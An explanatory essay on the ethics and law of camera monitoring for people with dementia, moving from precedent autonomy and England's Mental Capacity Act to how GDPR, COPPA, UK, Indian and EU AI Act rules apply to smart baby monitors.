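The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a second legal standard besides best interests. Under substituted judgement, a proxy tries to work out what the person would have chosen in the circumstances if she still had capacity. On the orthodox view, a proxy should first follow any written instructions the person left, then use substituted judgement based on her past decisions and values, and turn to best interests only if there is too little evidence of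 what she would have chosen.

The two standards often lead to the same decision, because much of what is good for a person depends on what she cares about. They diverge when she would have chosen something bad for her. Suppose a man would have refused a camera even if it meant lying on the floor until morning after a fall. A proxy following substituted judgement would refuse the camera, while one following best interests may accept it, although a proxy who knows how much he prized his privacy should give that a lot of weight.

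### Margo and precedent autonomy

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no apparent order, and struck Firlik as one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later imagined that Margo had signed an instruction before her illness refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) sets out Dworkin's two arguments for following the instruction and letting her die.

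One argument concerns autonomy. Dworkin argues that we should respect even people's bad decisions because deciding for themselves lets people live by their own sense of what matters. He rejects the explanation that people know their own interests best, since smokers often act against theirs. Margo can no longer make such decisions, and her signed instruction was the last one she made. Philosophers call the authority of such earlier decisions precedent autonomy.

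The other argument concerns her interests, which Dworkin divides into experiential and critical ones. An experiential interest is an interest in enjoying something, and it ends when the enjoyment ends. A critical interest is an interest in things turning out a certain way, even if the person isn't there to experience it, such as a sailor's interest in what happens to his boat after he dies. Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia is a critical interest, and Dworkin thinks it remains hers after she has forgotten it. Dworkin (1986) had already observed in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that what is best for someone with dementia at the time may not make her life better overall.

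The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that Margo signed without knowing what her life with dementia would be like. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* answers that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out. That is true, but most people can change their minds once they find out, and Margo can't. Dresser also argues that a proxy's decision affects only the present and the future, so interests Margo no longer has cannot guide it. Dresser's *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) reaches the fairly modest conclusion that proxies should sometimes disregard an instruction to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

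Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Many still value things, which is more than wanting them. A woman who values helping others thinks she is right to value it, her self-respect depends on it, and it matters to her apart from any pleasure she gets. She may be too confused to work out how to help anyone, but a proxy can help her do that. Jaworska concludes that the woman's present values should guide decisions about her as long as she can value things in this way.

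Carter suggests that Dworkin could reply with an analogy. If someone took a hallucinogen and announced new values, nobody would treat them as that person's own, and dementia alters the mind too. But a drug wears off, whereas Margo will not recover and disown what she says now, which is one reason to take it more seriously. Carter's own view is that a proxy should look for the person's authentic preferences, including her current settled dispositions, and that Margo should get the treatment.

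### Someone who hated cameras and someone who agreed to one

Franklin-Hall (2024) says that life-and-death cases may distort this debate, and begins *Remaining True to Ourselves* with a smaller one. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's, lives contentedly in a care home, where he wanders about half-dressed and gets little privacy in his room. Staff don't worry because he does not seem to mind, but his children do because he used to think privacy was essential to living with dignity.

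Dresser, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, once called it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the wellbeing of many severely impaired patients. On that view, some care home residents would have no privacy interest at all. Yet most people would object to someone filming a patient under anaesthetic, even though the patient feels nothing. Dresser could answer that the patient will wake up and mind, but the filming would probably still be harmful if the patient never woke.

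Franklin-Hall thinks that Mr Amato's old value still counts because of how he lost it. People who change their minds can say why, and others should then accept the new view in place of the old one. If dementia has removed Mr Amato's ability to understand why privacy mattered to him, he has not changed his mind, and his children have to weigh his old value alongside whatever he cares about now. This avoids an odd result of Jaworska's position, under which an old value stops counting when dementia takes it away and counts again once the person no longer cares about anything.

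Suppose a woman named Joan refused all her life to be photographed, and told her son she would never live under a camera. She now has moderate dementia and lives in a care home, where there is a camera in her bedroom. Staff say she is content, and she sometimes waves at the camera.

Her son should first find out what the waving means. If Joan thinks the camera is a lamp, her waving doesn't show that she accepts being watched. If she understands that staff can see her, Dresser would let the camera stay as long as it does her some good. Jaworska would look at what Joan values now. If she still asks for the door to be shut while she dresses, she still holds part of her old value, and staff should at least switch the camera off then. For Dworkin, the decision depends on why she hated cameras. If they made her self-conscious, that reason no longer applies because the feeling has gone. But if she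 believed that no adult should have to sleep under observation, her objection still stands and the camera should come down.

Franklin-Hall would also count Joan's present interests, such as walking around at night without a nurse accompanying her. Her son can often satisfy both these interests and her earlier views. Replacing the camera with a pressure mat beside the bed would respect the views Joan used to hold, with little loss to her now. Margo's proxy has no similar compromise available.

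In the reverse case, Peter loved gadgets and filmed his own front door. When he was diagnosed, he agreed in writing to a camera in his living room so that he could stay at home. Two years later, he hangs a towel over the camera and tells his daughter that a man is watching him.

Precedent autonomy seems to favour keeping the camera, but it supports Peter's permission much less than it supported Margo's refusal. He accepted the camera as a way of staying at home, and never thought that his life would be worse without one. Permission allows other people to do something but does not oblige them to, and consent is valid only if the person can withdraw it. An old permission therefore counts for little against a refusal today, although an old refusal may still count against a camera that the person no longer minds. The decision is hard if only the camera keeps Peter out of a care home, because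 his daughter would then have to weigh his distress against what he most wanted, which was to live at home. She should try every other kind of sensor first.

### The Mental Capacity Act, step by step

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires Peter's daughter to presume that he has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. She may not conclude that he lacks it merely because she thinks he is being unwise. Capacity depends on the decision and the time, according to Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, so she has to ask only whether Peter can decide about this camera now. He may be able to even if he can no longer manage his savings.

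Anyone who wants to put a camera in the home of a person with dementia must take all practicable steps to help that person decide before treating them as unable to. This could mean showing them the camera's picture on a phone, telling them who sees it, and raising the subject in the morning if that is when they are clearest. If the person can then understand and weigh the matter, the choice is theirs even if the family disagrees, as the Alzheimer's Society's *Can I install CCTV at home* advises. They may therefore keep the camera covered if they wish.

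If Peter cannot decide for himself, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests. Section 4 of the Act bars assumptions based on his condition or behaviour and gives a checklist. His daughter must consider whether he may regain capacity and whether the decision can wait until he does. She must involve him as far as practicable. She must also take account of his past and present wishes and feelings, beliefs and values, and consult other people close to him and any attorney or deputy, as Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* summarises. She therefore has to consider both the form Peter signed and the towel over the lens. The Act does not give priority to either past or present wishes, so it leaves the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser to the person deciding.

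The Act's last principle requires the decision-maker to consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the purpose as effectively. This is slightly weaker than the duty councils often describe, which is to choose the least restrictive option. The Alzheimer's Society suggests pressure pads, which don't film the person but can show that he has left the house. If only a camera will do, the family should put it only where it is needed, and never where he washes, dresses or uses the toilet. By the same reasoning, there is no reason to store the video if an alert is enough, and a system that looks for falls does not need to score his mood.

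In England, next of kin have no automatic power to decide for an adult who has lost capacity, though families often assume they do. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 does protect carers who reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that they are acting in the person's best interests. People who still have capacity can give a relative a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which takes effect only once they lose capacity and binds the relative to the same best interests test. A power covering only money would not authorise the relative to decide who may watch them. The Court of Protection can also appoint a deputy. People can make legally binding advance refusals of medical treatment, but a camera is probably not treatment, so a written refusal of cameras would be strong evidence of the person's wishes but would not bind anyone.

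Researchers testing the camera on Peter would face stricter rules. An approved ethics committee must agree to the study, which has to concern his condition or its care and require participants who lack capacity. If the study will not benefit him, the risk must be negligible and it must not significantly interfere with his freedom or privacy. The researchers must consult someone who knows him, and leave him out if that person advises he would have refused. They generally may not do anything he appears to object to, and must withdraw him if he signals that he wants to stop. The towel would therefore almost certainly end Peter's part in a study, while in ordinary care it is one item on his daughter's checklist.

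The Act's two official codes of practice give little guidance on this software. They date from 2007 and 2009, and nobody has updated them since, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. The government consulted on a new draft in 2022 but did not adopt it, and announced another consultation in October 2025.

### Article 12 and supported decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It obliges states to provide the support people need to exercise that capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further than many governments had expected and called on states to adopt supported decision-making in place of systems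 in which one adult decides for another. It said that if a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, her supporters should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

A supporter would help Peter explain what troubles him about the camera and try other arrangements with him, but could not overrule him for his own good. Critics reply that his will and his preferences may conflict. He wants to live at home and he wants the camera gone, and the convention does not settle which comes first. When dementia is very advanced, the best interpretation of someone's will is also close to substituted judgement.

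A careful decision under the English Act might well match one made under Article 12, since the checklist includes everything Peter wants. The two laws differ more when people are careless. A busy manager can write "best interests" on a form and mention the towel in a single line, which would be much harder if the law required the decision to follow Peter's wishes.

### Refusing without capacity

People with dementia may refuse a camera by covering the lens, unplugging it, becoming upset when they notice it, or moving to a chair outside its view. The legal weight of such behaviour became a prominent question in June 2026, when the UK Supreme Court overruled its leading case on deprivation of liberty.

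According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), human rights law treats people as deprived of liberty only if they have not validly consented to their confinement. The Supreme Court held that someone without legal capacity can give this consent by showing that she accepts her situation, provided she is conscious of her surroundings and has a basic understanding of how she lives. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) add in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that silence can amount to acceptance if the person had a realistic opportunity to object, and that sedatives matter because they can suppress objections. If someone in confinement does object, a court will usually find that she is deprived of her liberty.

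That finding brings independent checks on her care, so she can lose them if she is found to accept her situation. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The court gave more weight to what people without capacity say and do, broadly in line with Article 12, but this may lead to fewer outside reviews of how carers treat them.

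The ruling concerns confinement and does not authorise anyone to install a camera, though the court listed electronic monitoring among the measures that carers may overuse. The ruling's conditions would still be a sensible minimum for cameras. A resident who does not know that the black disc on her ceiling is a camera has not had a realistic opportunity to object to it.

A judge applied the new approach in October 2026 to a woman known as BW, who was "objecting as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". According to the Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026), the judge thought this was exactly the kind of case that legal safeguards exist for. The phrase is useful because it judges an objection by what the person is able to do. Someone who cannot speak or stand may only be able to object by turning her face to the wall.

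Such behaviour is often ambiguous. Peter may be cold, in pain or frightened of something else, and if he also hangs a towel over the television, he may not be objecting to the camera. His daughter could take the camera down for a week and see whether he settles. Ideally, the person watching for a change would not be the one who wanted the camera. The system may make dissent harder to notice, because it is likely to report a covered lens as a fault and prompt somebody to uncover it. Providers could easily reword the message to prompt a carer to check whether the person wanted the camera covered.

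Researchers who work with people with dementia have developed a method called process consent, in which they repeatedly check that the person still agrees instead of relying on a single signature. The nursing researcher Jan Dewing described a five-part version in 2007. The researcher learns how the person usually shows pleasure and discomfort, establishes what they can understand, seeks their initial agreement, watches for signs that they no longer agree, and gives feedback and support to them and their carers.

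A care home could adapt process consent for cameras by asking again at different times of day, whenever the camera gets a new function, and after any sign of distress. This takes up staff time, which cameras are supposed to save. Staff may also keep asking until they get a yes. One remedy is to let a refusal last as long as an agreement would, so that a resident who says no is not asked again every morning. Process consent can also miss distress at night, when the camera is running but there may be nobody in the room to notice that a resident is upset.

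### Rules for care homes and families

Most people would instinctively refuse CCTV in their own bedroom and bathroom, yet many are open to it for care home residents. John Chesterman, an Australian public advocate, illustrates this by asking readers how they would respond if the health department proposed to install it in their home for their protection. His example appears in *A Review of the International Evidence* (Davidson, McCartan and Best, 2020), which Northern Ireland's care regulator, the RQIA, commissioned from Queen's University Belfast.

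British and Irish guidance allows cameras in care homes, with varying degrees of caution. England's regulator neither recommends nor forbids them but expects a home to justify them in writing, and filming intimate care may require a ruling from the Court of Protection. The 2016 guidance from Northern Ireland's regulator, the RQIA, rules out cameras in rooms where residents normally receive personal care or can reasonably expect privacy. If a resident cannot consent, the home must be able to show that the benefits outweigh any loss of privacy or dignity. Ireland's National Disability Authority advised in 2015 against introducing CCTV in residential disability centres to detect or deter abuse, because abusers can move off camera and cameras will not change a poor culture.

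In Northern Ireland, scandals at Dunmurry Manor Care Home and Muckamore Abbey Hospital prompted calls for cameras, and the Adult Protection Bill of 2025 included a part on regulating them. Care Protect, a company with an interest in the result, told the Assembly's health committee that the law should not impose a blanket ban on cameras in private rooms. Farmer (2025), in *Submission to the Committee for Health*, also proposes that the regulator oversee firms that review footage, and that homes be able to monitor new residents for seven days before a formal review. Overseeing these firms would help residents regardless of who proposed it. But the seven-day period would come when a new resident is probably at her most disoriented and the staff know least about how she says no.

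More than a dozen US states have laws or rules on cameras that residents or their families install, beginning with Texas in 2001. In Illinois and Minnesota, if a medical professional determines that a resident cannot understand what monitoring involves, a representative may consent for her. But the representative must first ask the resident, explain the device and who may see the recordings, and tell her that she can decline. If she objects, the representative cannot consent on her behalf. The English Act does not give a resident without capacity this veto.

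A roommate must also consent, and may set conditions, such as pointing the camera away from her bed or turning it off while she dresses. If she refuses, the home must try to offer the first resident another room. Signs warn people entering the building, though these may not be enough for visitors. These laws mostly cover who may record, with little on what software may infer. Hogan Lovells' *Audio and video monitoring of patients in the U.S., EU, and UK*, written for hospitals and nursing facilities, warns that using recordings to train AI models may require further notice or consent.

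### Evidence from care homes

A best interests decision in favour of a camera needs some reason to think the camera will help. Davidson and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, of which 15 were qualitative and 23 concerned older people or people with dementia. Very few tested whether CCTV works in care homes, and Davidson and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to support using cameras. Their review included Hayward's earlier review of 43 papers on cameras in residential disability services, which found no clear evidence that cameras protected residents' welfare. Residents disliked the cameras and staff were suspicious.

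One Dutch study in the review compared 170 nursing home residents monitored by surveillance technology with 22 who were physically restrained. The monitored residents had a better quality of life, but after adjusting for other differences between the groups, the researchers could not attribute this to the technology. Even a clear result would have shown only that surveillance is better than physical restraint. In another study in the review, security staff watching video of teenagers in a residential treatment centre noticed 459 risky activities at night, while staff awake on site noticed six. That study followed only 14 young people, and noticing more incidents does not necessarily prevent them.

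Other studies explain why results may vary so much. Staff at seven Dutch dementia homes complained of unreliable sensors, and residents without electronic tags got through controlled doors alongside people who had them. An American researcher who had worked in two dementia units said that locked doors could frighten residents, while motion sensors let them wander and alerted staff when they reached the exit. Older people interviewed in Sweden felt that monitoring at home protected their privacy by keeping them out of institutions. However, they had agreed to be monitored, and many residents with dementia have not.

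Families and staff also want different things. In an American survey of staff in nursing homes and assisted living, 30% of facilities let families install cameras, and respondents named over 60% more disadvantages than advantages. They worried about roommates' privacy, dignity during intimate care and distrust of staff. Families may be more favourable, as Stephen and colleagues found with bedroom cameras. Staff have a personal interest in the decision because the cameras film them at work, but staff also see what happens during washing and dressing.

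A 2023 study of three Swedish nursing homes found some benefits from using cameras at night, according to Farmer's account. Staff, mostly on night shifts, reported disturbing residents less, and linked the cameras to better sleep and less use of sedatives. They also wanted more training. The researchers did not interview residents or relatives, so the better sleep is only the staff's impression. It is still plausible, because night checks can wake residents every two or three hours. A camera may be less intrusive than a torch in the face, if the home really does stop the checks. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) warns of the danger that technology will displace human care, and calls for validation in real settings.

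Care Protect's own figures look much better. Its reviewers sample recorded footage and report harm, near misses and training needs. In a 24-bed English dementia unit, the average number of reports per month fell from 54.3 in the first three months of monitoring in 2023 to 20.3 in the last three, a drop of 62.6%. In a 22-bed unit in Northern Ireland, it fell by half, from 12.7 to 6.3.

These are a vendor's data on its own product. There are no counts from before monitoring began, and none from similar units without cameras. Staff may have improved, or the reviewers may have become used to what they saw. The company also stresses that 257 of the 303 reports in the English unit came from private rooms, but its reviewers watched those rooms for twice as long as communal areas. Private rooms produced 5.6 times as many reports in total, but only about 2.8 times as many per hour watched.

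Care Protect also claims that systems like its own could have prevented the failures at Dunmurry Manor and Muckamore Abbey. Two audits without a comparison group cannot establish that. Davidson and colleagues note that in both scandals, staff or relatives had raised concerns before anyone checked the recordings, although the footage at Muckamore then exposed further problems.

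## Data protection rules for recordings of children

Laws on cameras in care homes mostly cover who may record. Data protection law also covers what a company does with the recording afterwards, including what it infers from the recording, how long it keeps it and who can have it deleted. Most rules on children's data assume the child is using an app or a website. A baby recorded in her cot isn't using either, and her parents opened the account, so it can be hard to tell which rules protect her.

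### What the GDPR asks of a camera company

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person that someone handles by automated means, including a video of a baby sent to her mother's phone. The main duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Parents who film for purely household purposes are exempt, but the company that provides the monitoring service is not, and it is normally the controller. Another company that labels the baby's cries strictly on the provider's instructions is only a processor, with lighter duties. If it also uses the cries to improve its own products, it becomes a controller too.

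Every controller needs a legal basis, and Article 6 lists six. Consent is the best known, but a baby can't give it. The contract basis applies only if the person whose data the company uses is a party to the contract. Philips relies on its contract with the parent for streaming, which is a valid basis for using the parent's own details. The baby is not a party to that contract, so the wording of Article 6 does not obviously allow Philips to use her image on this basis.

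Legitimate interests are a better fit. A controller may process data when necessary for its own legitimate interests or someone else's, such as the parents', unless the interests of the observed person override them, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Under Recital 47, this assessment takes into account what that person could reasonably expect. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, which guide interpretation but create no duties.) A baby has no expectations about data, so somebody has to judge what would be reasonable on her behalf. Showing her parents a live picture is surely reasonable, but keeping two years of footage to develop the next model of camera probably isn't.

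Public hospitals can't use legitimate interests as the legal basis for their official tasks, but they can use the task itself if the law assigns it to them. Another legal basis is vital interests, which Recital 46 limits to interests essential for life. It might justify an alarm for a baby who stops breathing in her sleep, but it is unlikely to justify a sleep score for a healthy baby.

### Health data, including guesses about health

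Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or care by professionals bound to secrecy. Legitimate interests are not an exception. A clinic can therefore analyse a baby's breathing as part of her treatment, but a company selling to parents usually has to get explicit consent. Philips does this for its sleep and breathing analysis.

An inferred diagnosis almost certainly counts as health data. Recital 35's description of health data covers information about a person's past, current or future health, and expressly mentions disability and disease risk, whatever the source. The EU's Court of Justice has also read the protected categories broadly. In a 2022 case about sexual orientation, it held that they include information from which someone could deduce a protected fact. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data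 even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A monthly autism score for a healthy infant would therefore be health data from the first month, even if the software did no better than chance.

It is less clear whether the raw video is health data, because almost any film of a person shows something about her health. Under guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, the answer depends on what the controller is trying to learn. Footage from a camera that a hospital uses to monitor a patient's condition is health data, but footage that happens to show someone in a wheelchair is not automatically health data. By this test, an ordinary clip of a sleeping baby can become health data when her father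 gives it to a general-purpose model and asks whether her breathing looks normal.

Article 9 treats biometric data similarly. Under Recital 51, a photograph counts as biometric data only if someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. A camera can show twins in one room without processing biometric data, but if it builds a template of each twin's face to log their sleep separately, it is processing biometric data and the provider needs an exception under Article 9.

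### Why Article 8 does not cover a cot camera

Article 8, the GDPR's best-known provision on children, applies only to online services offered "directly to a child". If such a service relies on consent, a child of 16 or over can give it herself, and whoever holds parental responsibility for a younger child must give or authorise it. Countries may lower the age to 13. A cot camera is offered to adults, so Article 8 does not cover it.

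Parents can consent for an infant, but their authority to do so comes from national law on parental responsibility. Article 8 does not require the provider to verify that the person consenting is a parent, although Article 7 requires it to be able to prove that it has valid consent. A grandmother who sets up a camera as a present may well have no authority to agree to its analysis of the infant's breathing.

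The rest of the regulation applies in full. Article 5 requires the company to collect data for specified purposes, to collect no more than is necessary for those purposes, and to delete or anonymise the data once they are met. These duties all apply even with consent. If an alarm needs only the last 30 seconds of video, a parent's consent does not make it lawful to store video of the whole night.

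Recital 38 of the GDPR calls for specific protection when companies use children's data for marketing or to build personality or user profiles. A nightly score that follows a child for years comes close to such a profile. Under Recital 71, software alone should not make decisions about a child that have legal or similarly significant effects. A sleep score on a phone isn't a decision of that kind, because a parent reads it and chooses what to do. A nursery that let software reject applicants based on a developmental risk score would face much greater legal risk. Article 22, the binding provision on automated decisions, doesn't mention children, so regulators have treated the recital as strong guidance instead of an absolute ban.

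### Deleting a childhood

Under Article 17, a person can require a controller to erase her data on several grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or never had a lawful basis for using it. She can also require erasure by withdrawing consent, unless the controller has another lawful basis for keeping the data. A controller that keeps using old data after a parent withdraws consent should therefore be able to name that other basis. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal claims, legal obligations and some research.

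The right to erasure belongs to the observed person. Her parents exercise it while she is too young, and she can take over when she is able to. Under Recital 65, people who consented to data processing as children without fully understanding the risks can still ask for deletion as adults. A person whose parents consented for her has at least as strong a claim. She cannot use the ground in Article 17 that covers data from the services for children described in Article 8, but the other grounds should usually be enough.

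Companies often answer worries about stored recordings by saying they have anonymised them, and the GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* describes a test that the EDPB published for consultation in July 2026. Data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other records or infer something about the person from it. If the data fail any of these three conditions, the company has to look further. A file of one baby's cries, stored every night under the same device number, fails at least the first. The EDPB accepts that the result may vary between organisations because they have different means of identifying people.

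This part of European law is still changing. EDPB's *Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) lists children's data as a strategic priority, and Europrivacy reports that the board was still drafting guidelines on the subject in June. That month the board also urged legislators not to adopt a narrower definition of personal data, which the European Commission had proposed in its Digital Omnibus package. The narrower definition would make it easier for a company that receives recordings without names to argue that it holds no personal data.

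### The American rule after the 2025 amendments

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule under the act. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended that rule effective 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

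Under eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, a company's basic duty is to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing a child's personal information. The company must make a reasonable effort to check that the person consenting is a parent, for example through a card payment or a signed form. Videos and sound files containing a child's image or voice already counted as personal information before the rule was amended. The amended text adds biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise someone automatically, such as voiceprints, gait patterns and face templates.

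Companies asked the Federal Trade Commission to cover biometric identifiers only when a company uses them to identify a child. The Commission refused, partly because companies could then stockpile the data for later use. It also reasoned that these identifiers rarely change and might identify a child for life. The American definition is wider than the European one in this respect, since Article 9 of the GDPR protects biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone.

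The agency also dropped a proposal to count all data derived from a child's voice, gait or face as biometric identifiers, after many commenters called it vague or too broad. A voiceprint counts as one, but the label "hungry" on a baby's cry does not. The label might still be personal information under a catch-all for information about a child that a company collects from the child and combines with an identifier. A company could reply that it collected only the cry and produced the label itself. The GDPR is much clearer about whether it protects inferences as well as recordings.

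Under the amended rule, a parent must also be able to accept a service without accepting disclosure of the child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The company needs separate consent for any disclosure that is not integral. *US children's privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent to use* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives targeted advertising as an example of sharing that a parent can refuse. If a cot camera sends recordings of cries to an outside company for labelling, that disclosure is probably integral to the labelling feature but not to the live video.

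Data Protection Report's *FTC’s COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) lists the ban on keeping children's data indefinitely among the substantive changes. A company may keep the data only as long as the purpose reasonably requires, and must publish a written policy with a timeframe for deletion. The rule sets no maximum number of days, so a ten-year period would not count as indefinite if the company published it and could defend it.

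### Does a monitor collect data "from" a baby?

COPPA's duties apply only to information that a company collects from a child. If a baby's parents are the source, because they bought the camera and run the account, those duties don't apply to recordings of her.

Staff guidance from the Federal Trade Commission supports that reading. *Complying with COPPA* says the law does not cover information about children that companies collect online from parents or other adults. A grandparent, for example, can upload a photograph of a child to a general website without triggering the rule. The 2025 amendments similarly note that, in age checks, information about a visitor's age is not personal information under the rule if it comes from a source other than the child. The rule's definition of an operator also refers to the "users of or visitors to" a service, a phrase that does not easily describe a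 sleeping infant.

But the rule defines collection as gathering information from a child "by any means". The staff's examples involve an adult who picks a photograph and uploads it. A baby monitor picks up the child's voice directly, and no adult handles the recording before the company does. Smart speakers and connected toys work in much the same way, and the same guidance treats them as covered. It also doesn't seem to matter much that an adult owns the account. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and those children were generally talking to devices their parents had set up.

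The rule also applies to a general service that has actual knowledge it is collecting information from a child. A baby monitor company would therefore be covered even if it argued that its product isn't directed to children, because it could hardly deny knowing that the monitor collects information from a child.

The most direct precedent is a March 2026 inquiry by the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), an industry self-regulator, into two smart bassinets from Dorel. The bassinets sort a baby's cries into categories using software from Zoundream, which also labels cries for Philips. According to BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel’s AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026), CARU treated the cries as audio data from children under 13. It found reasonable security and no undisclosed secondary uses, but Dorel lacked a compliant privacy policy, direct notice to parents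 and a way to verify their consent. A companion inquiry accepted Dorel's claim that it keeps the cries anonymous, but this didn't remedy these shortcomings, presumably because a recording of a child's voice is personal information when the microphone picks it up. Dorel agreed to comply.

CARU's view carries some weight because it runs the country's first COPPA safe harbor (BBB National Programs, 2020). Safe harbors are FTC-approved industry schemes that check compliance. But CARU can't bind the FTC or a court. The staff guidance doesn't bind the FTC either, and it is partly out of date. Its list of personal information omits biometric identifiers, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Children’s Privacy* page now refers readers to the revised rule.

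The question is therefore unsettled. The words "by any means" somewhat favour the view that a microphone over a cot collects sound from the baby, but a provider could argue the opposite in good faith. Feeding times that a mother types into the app clearly come from her, as does a clip she uploads to a chatbot, so COPPA probably gives a baby no protection when the baby's parents consult a general-purpose model.

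Whether COPPA applies matters more for storage, sharing and deletion than for consent, because the parents have usually agreed to something anyway. Where COPPA doesn't apply, the FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did in 2013 against TRENDnet, after strangers had broken into the company's internet cameras and watched babies asleep. State privacy laws may also protect the recordings, but HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, usually won't. JD Supra's *Children's Products and the Internet of Things* explains that HIPAA mainly binds health plans, clearinghouses and health care providers, so a monitor bought in a shop is most likely not covered, though the same device from a hospital may be.

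Congress has been considering extending COPPA to older children. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in March 2026 to cover everyone under 17, but it stalled in the House, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). In June the House passed its own package, 267 to 117. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum* (2026) reports that the package would extend COPPA to children up to 14 and add new protections for teenagers up to 17, but that Senate passage was uncertain. Neither age change would help an infant, but both would matter for cameras that stay in a bedroom into early adolescence, as Nanit plans. Children have most reason to want COPPA's protection at that age, and it now ends at 13.

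### The UK's code and India's ban

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU and added a statutory Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021. Its 15 standards apply to online services that people under 18 are likely to access. These services must put the child's best interests first, set privacy to high by default and keep profiling off unless there is a compelling reason for it. A service that lets parents monitor a child's online activity or track her location must show her an obvious sign when they are doing so. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote part of this approach into statute by requiring companies that design such services to consider how best to protect and support children.

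The code covers connected toys and devices, but it is doubtful that it applies to a cot camera, because a baby doesn't access the camera in any ordinary sense. If the camera is still there when the child is six and she asks it for a story, she is using it, and the provider should then treat her as a user with a claim to know when it is recording.

India relies less on consent. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires verifiable parental consent for anyone under 18, but it also bans companies from tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them, even with a parent's consent. The rules published in November 2025 exempt health professionals where a child's health requires it, schools for education and safety, and crèche staff who look after infants, for the children's safety. These duties were due to take effect in May 2027, 18 months after the rules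 were published.

Companies that sell monitors to families have no general exemption. Read literally, the ban would let a crèche analyse a baby's sleep for her safety but prohibit a company from offering her parents the same analysis at home. The Act doesn't define behavioural monitoring, so a regulator could decide that an alarm for stopped breathing monitors the body, not behaviour. That would be harder to argue for a sleep score. The government can also add exemptions, and it will probably have to if it wants these popular monitors to remain legal.

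### Inferring emotions in a nursery

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even with consent. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and tiredness as emotions. The ban also doesn't cover detecting a smile, unless the system infers a feeling from it.

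The Philips camera's cry labels "hungry" and "sleepy" describe physical states, but its "irritated" label looks like an emotion. The ban doesn't apply at home, so parents may use that label there. A nursery school that installed the same software would have to remove the label or show a medical or safety reason for it. A crèche that only minds babies is harder to classify, because it may not be an educational institution. But it is certainly a workplace, so a camera that scored the carers' moods along with the children's would be unlawful there.

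Outside these two settings, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the ban in place.

### One cot camera in four jurisdictions

Suppose a couple buy a camera that streams video of their baby, analyses her breathing and sends recordings of her cries to another company for labelling. The provider stores the clips in the cloud.

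| Rules | Who must agree | What the provider may keep, and for how long | Who can have it deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A parent, explicitly, for the breathing analysis; the live picture may rest on legitimate interests | What each purpose needs, with no set number of days | A parent now, the child later |
| UK | Much the same as in the EU | Much the same, with stricter defaults if the child starts using the device | A parent now, the child later |
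| US, if COPPA applies | A verified parent, with separate consent for non-essential sharing | What the purpose reasonably requires, never indefinitely, under a published policy | A parent |
| US, if COPPA does not apply | Usually whoever accepts the terms | Largely what the terms permit, within consumer and state law | Depends on the terms and the state |
| India, once the rules apply | A verified parent, who cannot authorise behavioural monitoring | What the purpose needs, until it ends or the parent withdraws consent, unless another law requires longer | A parent until the child is 18, then the child |

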